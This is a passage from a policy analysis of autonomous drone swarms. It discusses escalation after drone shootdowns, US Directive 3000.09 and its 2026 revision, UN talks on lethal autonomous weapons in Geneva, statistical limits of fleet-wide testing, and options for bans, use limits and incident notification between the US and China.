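President Donald Trump gave the clearest statement of this reasoning in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft. He called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, writing on Twitter that a general had told him 150 people would die and that this was not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone. The United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead.

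Direct talks between governments can also help prevent escalation. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, and the United States did not retaliate with force. All these cases involved single drones and leaders who had hours or days to decide, so they are better evidence about losing a drone than about two swarms already firing at each other.

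Horowitz adds that leaders dislike limiting their own options and want to control escalation, while militaries want weapons that work. Both have reasons to keep people involved in the most dangerous decisions. These incentives do not always prevent accidents. The US Army also wanted its Patriot batteries to work, but they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

Drones' low cost makes their loss tolerable, but it also makes people readier to send them and to shoot at them. After the Global Hawk shootdown, an Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire at a crewed American aircraft nearby. If so, the drone was a target partly because it had no crew. Each incident may then be less dangerous, but incidents may also become more common. If using drones halves the chance that an incident escalates but doubles the number of incidents, the overall risk of escalation does not fall.

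Autonomous weapons might also make governments more willing to start wars deliberately. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, used a game-theoretic model of two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. It found that these weapons could make war more likely by improving the chances of success, lowering the economic cost or increasing the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain. Robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention in the dissertation's scenario, which is a reason to doubt that voters will back a war simply because robots would do the fighting.

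Uncrewed weapons can still kill people. If a shared fault sent thirty armed drones into a foreign town and they killed residents, that country's leaders would be deciding how to respond to the deaths of their own citizens, which would matter much more to them than whether the attacker had lost only machines.

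## Rules, testing and arms control

Few agreed rules deal with an accident in which one country's drones kill another country's residents. The existing rules mostly concern how a military designs, approves and uses its own autonomous weapons. Four questions help to show what each would do about a swarm:

- Does it cover the software that commands the group, as well as the drones?
- Does it require tests for failures that affect the whole fleet?
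- Does it preserve a person's power to stop an attack?
- Does it require a government to tell others about an accident?

The table compares the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, a political declaration that the United States launched in 2023, and a draft from UN talks in Geneva.

| Text | Commanding software | Fleet-wide tests | Power to stop | Notice to other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
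| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Arguable | Realistic tests, but none specifically for this | Yes, with gaps | None |
| Political declaration (2023) | Yes, in general terms | General testing only | Yes, in general terms | None |
| UN draft (December 2025) | Arguable | General testing only | Yes, or automatic deactivation | None |

### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon the standard view, because the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many scholars use similar definitions.

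The directive does not ban any type of weapon. The Department of Defense says senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. Exemptions include some supervised defences against incoming attacks, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision clarified the process without adding major new limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light".

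The directive sets fairly demanding rules for stopping an attack. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions off. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its link may not choose targets that no operator had selected. This last rule does not apply to weapons approved as autonomous, so a swarm with that approval could keep choosing targets after losing contact and still comply.

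The directive also requires realistic testing, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", and retesting after software changes. These requirements come close to a test for fleet-wide failure, but they do not specify how many vehicles must take part. A trial with four drones could miss a fault that appears only with a hundred.

### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), directing the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements and ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon had 90 days, until about 3 September, to complete the update. It is unclear whether officials met this deadline, so the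 2023 version of the directive may no longer be in force.

In a letter that month, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire against American troops. Gallego (2026) also wrote that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in a country where an accident happened, which gives an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". He asked about software that recommends targets as well as the weapons themselves. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. That doubt seems justified for shared failures, because a mistake in the policy would affect every programme under it.

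Congress may write some of the rules into law. A Senate committee approved detailed provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI in 2026. Under the House committee's version, the Pentagon would have to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but would have more freedom. It is uncertain whether the Senate provisions will win final passage, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

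### The political declaration

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is broader and weaker than the directive. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. It covers military AI in general, including software that assigns targets, even if nobody calls that software a weapon.

States that endorse the declaration agree to test military AI throughout its life, train people to avoid automation bias, and keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments are not legally binding. The declaration sets no standard for testing and does not require states to report accidents.

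### The November decision in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. A group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons there for about a decade.

Before the November 2026 review conference, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty text in 2027. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

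The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), delegates instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The delegates will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, calls the result a collapse. The conference's Swiss president called it a "significant step forward". Both descriptions are a little too strong. The group previously had to formulate "elements of an instrument", and it may now draft the instrument itself. But any state that blocked a treaty in November can do so again in 2028.

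### The Red Cross, the United States, Russia and China

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. It would allow others only with limits on their targets, area, duration and scale, and only if a person can intervene. JURIST reports that after the November conference, the ICRC regretted the lack of an "immediate negotiation mandate".

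The United States favours voluntary norms. It had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

Russia argues that existing law is enough. In September, its delegate said he saw no convincing case for more restrictions, argued that states should decide for themselves how to keep weapons under human control, and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. These remarks come from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

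China sounds more favourable to new rules, and its delegate told the same meeting that it supported developing them within the convention. But it has defined the weapons it considers unacceptable very narrowly. A Chinese working paper from 2022 gives them five characteristics:

1. They carry enough explosive or other payload to kill.
2. No person intervenes or has control at any point while they carry out their task.
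3. Nobody can terminate the attack once it has begun.
4. They kill or injure indiscriminately.
5. They learn from their surroundings and develop in ways that exceed human expectations.

If the definition requires all five features, almost no real swarm would qualify. Commanders want to be able to recall their own weapons, so designers will normally include an abort order. That alone would exclude the swarm, apparently even if jamming blocked the order. Weapons that are merely difficult to stop, or that all make the same mistake, would need separate rules.

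According to Lundgren and Wood, Britain also once used a narrow definition of autonomy, which required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and so let the government say that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

### What the UN text covers

The most detailed public guide to a future agreement is the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of 18 December 2025 by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The draft does not mention swarms, but it describes such a system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components", which could include a swarm and its controller.

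States should limit the types of target a weapon can attack by itself, where and for how long it can do so, and how many attacks it can make. For a swarm, the effect of such limits depends on what counts as one weapon. A limit of ten attacks per weapon would let a swarm of 100 drones make 1,000 attacks if each drone counts as a weapon, but only ten if the whole swarm counts as one.

The testing provisions require realistic simulations of how states would use the weapons. States should also review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. A new recognition model for a whole fleet would presumably need a review, but a routine settings file might not, even if it could ground the fleet.

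States should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Under that wording, a drone that shuts down after an hour might comply even if nobody could stop it sooner, for example when a commander notices a mistake after five minutes.

States must also have internal ways to investigate and report possible violations of the laws of war, but they do not have to notify the other country. The requirement might not cover an accident that broke no law, such as a malfunction that sent an unarmed scout over a border.

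The question of legal force was still undecided, and this affected what the experts could write in the final report they adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The day before, their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained a late draft to delegates. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, he had removed a paragraph because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening their existing obligations. Austria's delegate regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things.

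He had also shortened another paragraph to avoid "interfering in internal matters". Judging by its position, this was probably the paragraph on incidents, and shortening it would make a duty to notify other governments even less likely.

Austria later complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) ("AI Weapons With a Lower 'Human Control' Threshold") reported that wording on human control and protection had been dropped. Some of the wording on human control evidently survived, because Türkiye's delegate said for the record that the references to "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard (United Nations). He added that they should not require constant direct human control.

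Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argues that the report falls short of the progress states had made but is still a good enough basis for a treaty. That seems right for weapons in general, but negotiators would still have to add rules for swarms on shared failures and notice of accidents.

### The drone or the software that assigns targets

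An autonomous weapon can be hard to define because one machine may choose the target that another attacks. Suppose a program receives video from 20 scouts, ranks the vehicles they find and sends coordinates to 40 attack drones. No person chooses the targets, but each attack drone only flies to the coordinates it receives, so considered alone it is no more autonomous than a cruise missile.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS argue that the Pentagon's definition misses this program because it covers what the munition does rather than the software controlling it, according to Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026). In their view, software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and times attacks across hundreds of vehicles already selects and engages targets in practice. They want the government to own that software layer and build evaluation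 of the AI into it.

Their criticism identifies a weakness, but the directive may cover more than they suggest. Its term "weapon system" could include the program that assigns targets. The directive also defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) points out, so the program cannot be the operator who selected the targets. On that reading, the scouts, program and attack drones together form an autonomous weapon. A contractor might still submit only the attack drone for review, and officials who read the definition narrowly could accept that.

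The UN experts have moved towards the broader reading. Their September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", and drops the December draft's requirement of functional integration. The chair told delegates that the meaning had not really changed, but the legal scholar Aurel Sari disagrees in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

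Sari's example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two could be said to operate together. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so nobody could list the weapon's parts in advance. The new wording also covers anything "capable" of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Sari thinks ordinary sensors and analysis software might therefore need the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty on the laws of war, requires for new weapons.

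The broad definition is better for shared failures because it covers the program and picture that the weapons have in common. But reviewing every sensor that might feed a swarm would be impractical. Reviewers could start with the parts that can change which targets several weapons attack. These include the recognition model, the shared picture and the planning software, but usually not a weather station.

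Lundgren and Wood think it is a mistake to search for a single definition of autonomous weapons. The standard definition covers missile interceptors and even landmines, and the UN's reference to loss of life barely narrows it, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people. They propose that governments start with a basic definition and add details for each purpose. A testing rule for swarms could then add the number of vehicles and the parts they share, without having to define every other autonomous weapon.

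### Testing systems together

CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) argues that testing autonomous systems one at a time misses dangers that arise when they operate together. It opens with an imagined case from 2035, in which a surveillance drone spots what looks like an enemy tank and a commander sends two armed drones from different manufacturers. One identifies the vehicle as a tank, while the other, with equal confidence, identifies it as a friendly personnel carrier. Their batteries are running low, and jamming prevents them from asking a person.

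Each drone might have passed its own tests, but nobody had decided what the pair should do if their decisions conflicted. CNAS therefore recommends standards for behaviour as well as communications. Two drones can exchange messages perfectly and still have incompatible rules about which one gives way or which identification takes precedence.

It also recommends that testing authorities coordinate across the armed services and that developers share simulation tools so that incompatibilities show up early. These proposals address accidents like the July 2025 boat collision well, but they protect less fully against drones that agree with one another and are all wrong. A common simulator could make that problem worse, because a mistake in how it represents haze or jamming would mislead every company that used it. Testers could reduce this risk by keeping a second, separately built simulator that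 developers cannot tune their software against.

### Why trials miss rare joint failures

A large trial can produce a lot of data about individual drones but very little about failures of the whole swarm. Suppose testers fly 100 drones together on 30 missions without a failure. If drones fail independently, those 3,000 drone flights are enough to rule out a failure rate above about 0.1% per flight with 95% confidence. But the swarm flew only 30 missions, so with the same confidence testers can rule out only a joint failure rate above about 9.5% per mission.

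To show that total losses occur less than once in 200 missions, the rate in the earlier beta-factor example, testers would need 598 missions without a total loss. If the drones were single-use weapons at LUCAS's price of $35,000, the tests would use up 59,800 of them and cost about $2.1 billion. Reusable drones would make testing much cheaper. Any important software update during testing could make the earlier results less relevant.

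Some joint failures also occur only when several conditions coincide. A fault might appear only in fog, during a partial loss of communications and just after a new group joins. If each condition independently occurs in one trial in ten, all three coincide in one trial in 1,000, and a programme of 100 trials would have about a 10% chance of encountering the combination.

Testers can improve those odds by causing the conditions deliberately. Twenty conditions that can each be on or off have more than a million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every on/off combination of any three conditions. Testers can do most of this work with simulations and unarmed vehicles. The tests can still miss a fault that depends on a condition nobody thought to list, such as the long running times that exposed the Patriot's timing error.

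A requirement for fleet-wide tests should therefore cover what happens after a shared failure as well as how often one occurs. Testers could give every simulated drone the same wrong position, or cut off the whole group from its operator, and check whether the drones hold their fire and stay inside their permitted area. If they do, the test shows that the swarm can limit the damage from that failure, even if nobody knows how rare the failure is.

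### The US–China channel for AI incidents

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Of the measures here, this channel comes closest to a system for notifying another country of an accident. It could help a government explain a stray swarm before the other side retaliates.

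Its value depends on details such as who answers at night and whether a drone accident counts as an AI incident before anyone knows that software caused it. A useful first message could report the number of drones, their last known position, whether they carry weapons and whether they have received an order to stop, even if it didn't explain the fault. However, the other side might not believe the message.

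Contact can also fail for political reasons. The Pentagon said China declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account of the talks, called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

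Bessent's account is weak evidence of a commitment, even if it is accurate. "Involved" could mean approving each target or approving an entire operation the day before. In their accounts of a November 2024 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, both governments affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement is firmer but much narrower, and it does not restrict conventional swarms.

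### A ban, limits on use or national rules

If states obeyed it, a ban would stop shared software from choosing human targets. It would also reduce the pressure to give up human checks before a rival does. States agreed to a similarly early ban in 1995, when they prohibited blinding lasers. But a ban on every autonomous weapon would include missile defences that many countries already rely on. Most proposals therefore combine a ban on some weapons with limits on the rest, as Switzerland's delegate described in September. JURIST reports that Stop Killer Robots (2026) first counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' text, and by the time of the conference counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

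Inspectors could not easily verify a ban on attacks without human approval. Software determines whether a drone waits for approval, and a military could change that software after an inspection. States could keep sealed, time-stamped records of each approval and open them after a disputed attack. But they would be reluctant to reveal secret systems, and a government that broke the ban might also falsify its records.

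Limits on use fit swarms better because they restrict the damage even if the software is wrong. A cap on the number of drones in the air, the time they can attack or the area they can enter would limit the damage from faults, deception and mistaken orders. But an enemy who knew the limits could exploit them, for instance by waiting for the drones' time to run out. Militaries could keep the exact figures secret, but this would make compliance harder to check.

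Outsiders can verify some limits from physical evidence. If drones that fly at 30 metres per second are limited to 30 minutes of operation, they can travel at most 54 kilometres in still air. Wreckage 80 kilometres from a known launch site would suggest a violation, unless the wind was very strong. The wreckage would not show which types of target the software was set to attack, or whether anyone could have stopped the drone.

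National rules can come into force without waiting for 128 governments. A military can enforce them through its own chain of command and base them on classified test results that it would never share at the UN talks in Geneva. The United States has had such a policy, Directive 3000.09, since 2012, while the UN talks have yet to produce an agreement. But a government can change its own rules quickly, as the 90-day deadline for the directive shows, and other countries have no right to check whether it follows them. The Pentagon has disclosed very little, even to the American public, about how it applies the directive or which weapons have been through the review, according to DefenseScoop.
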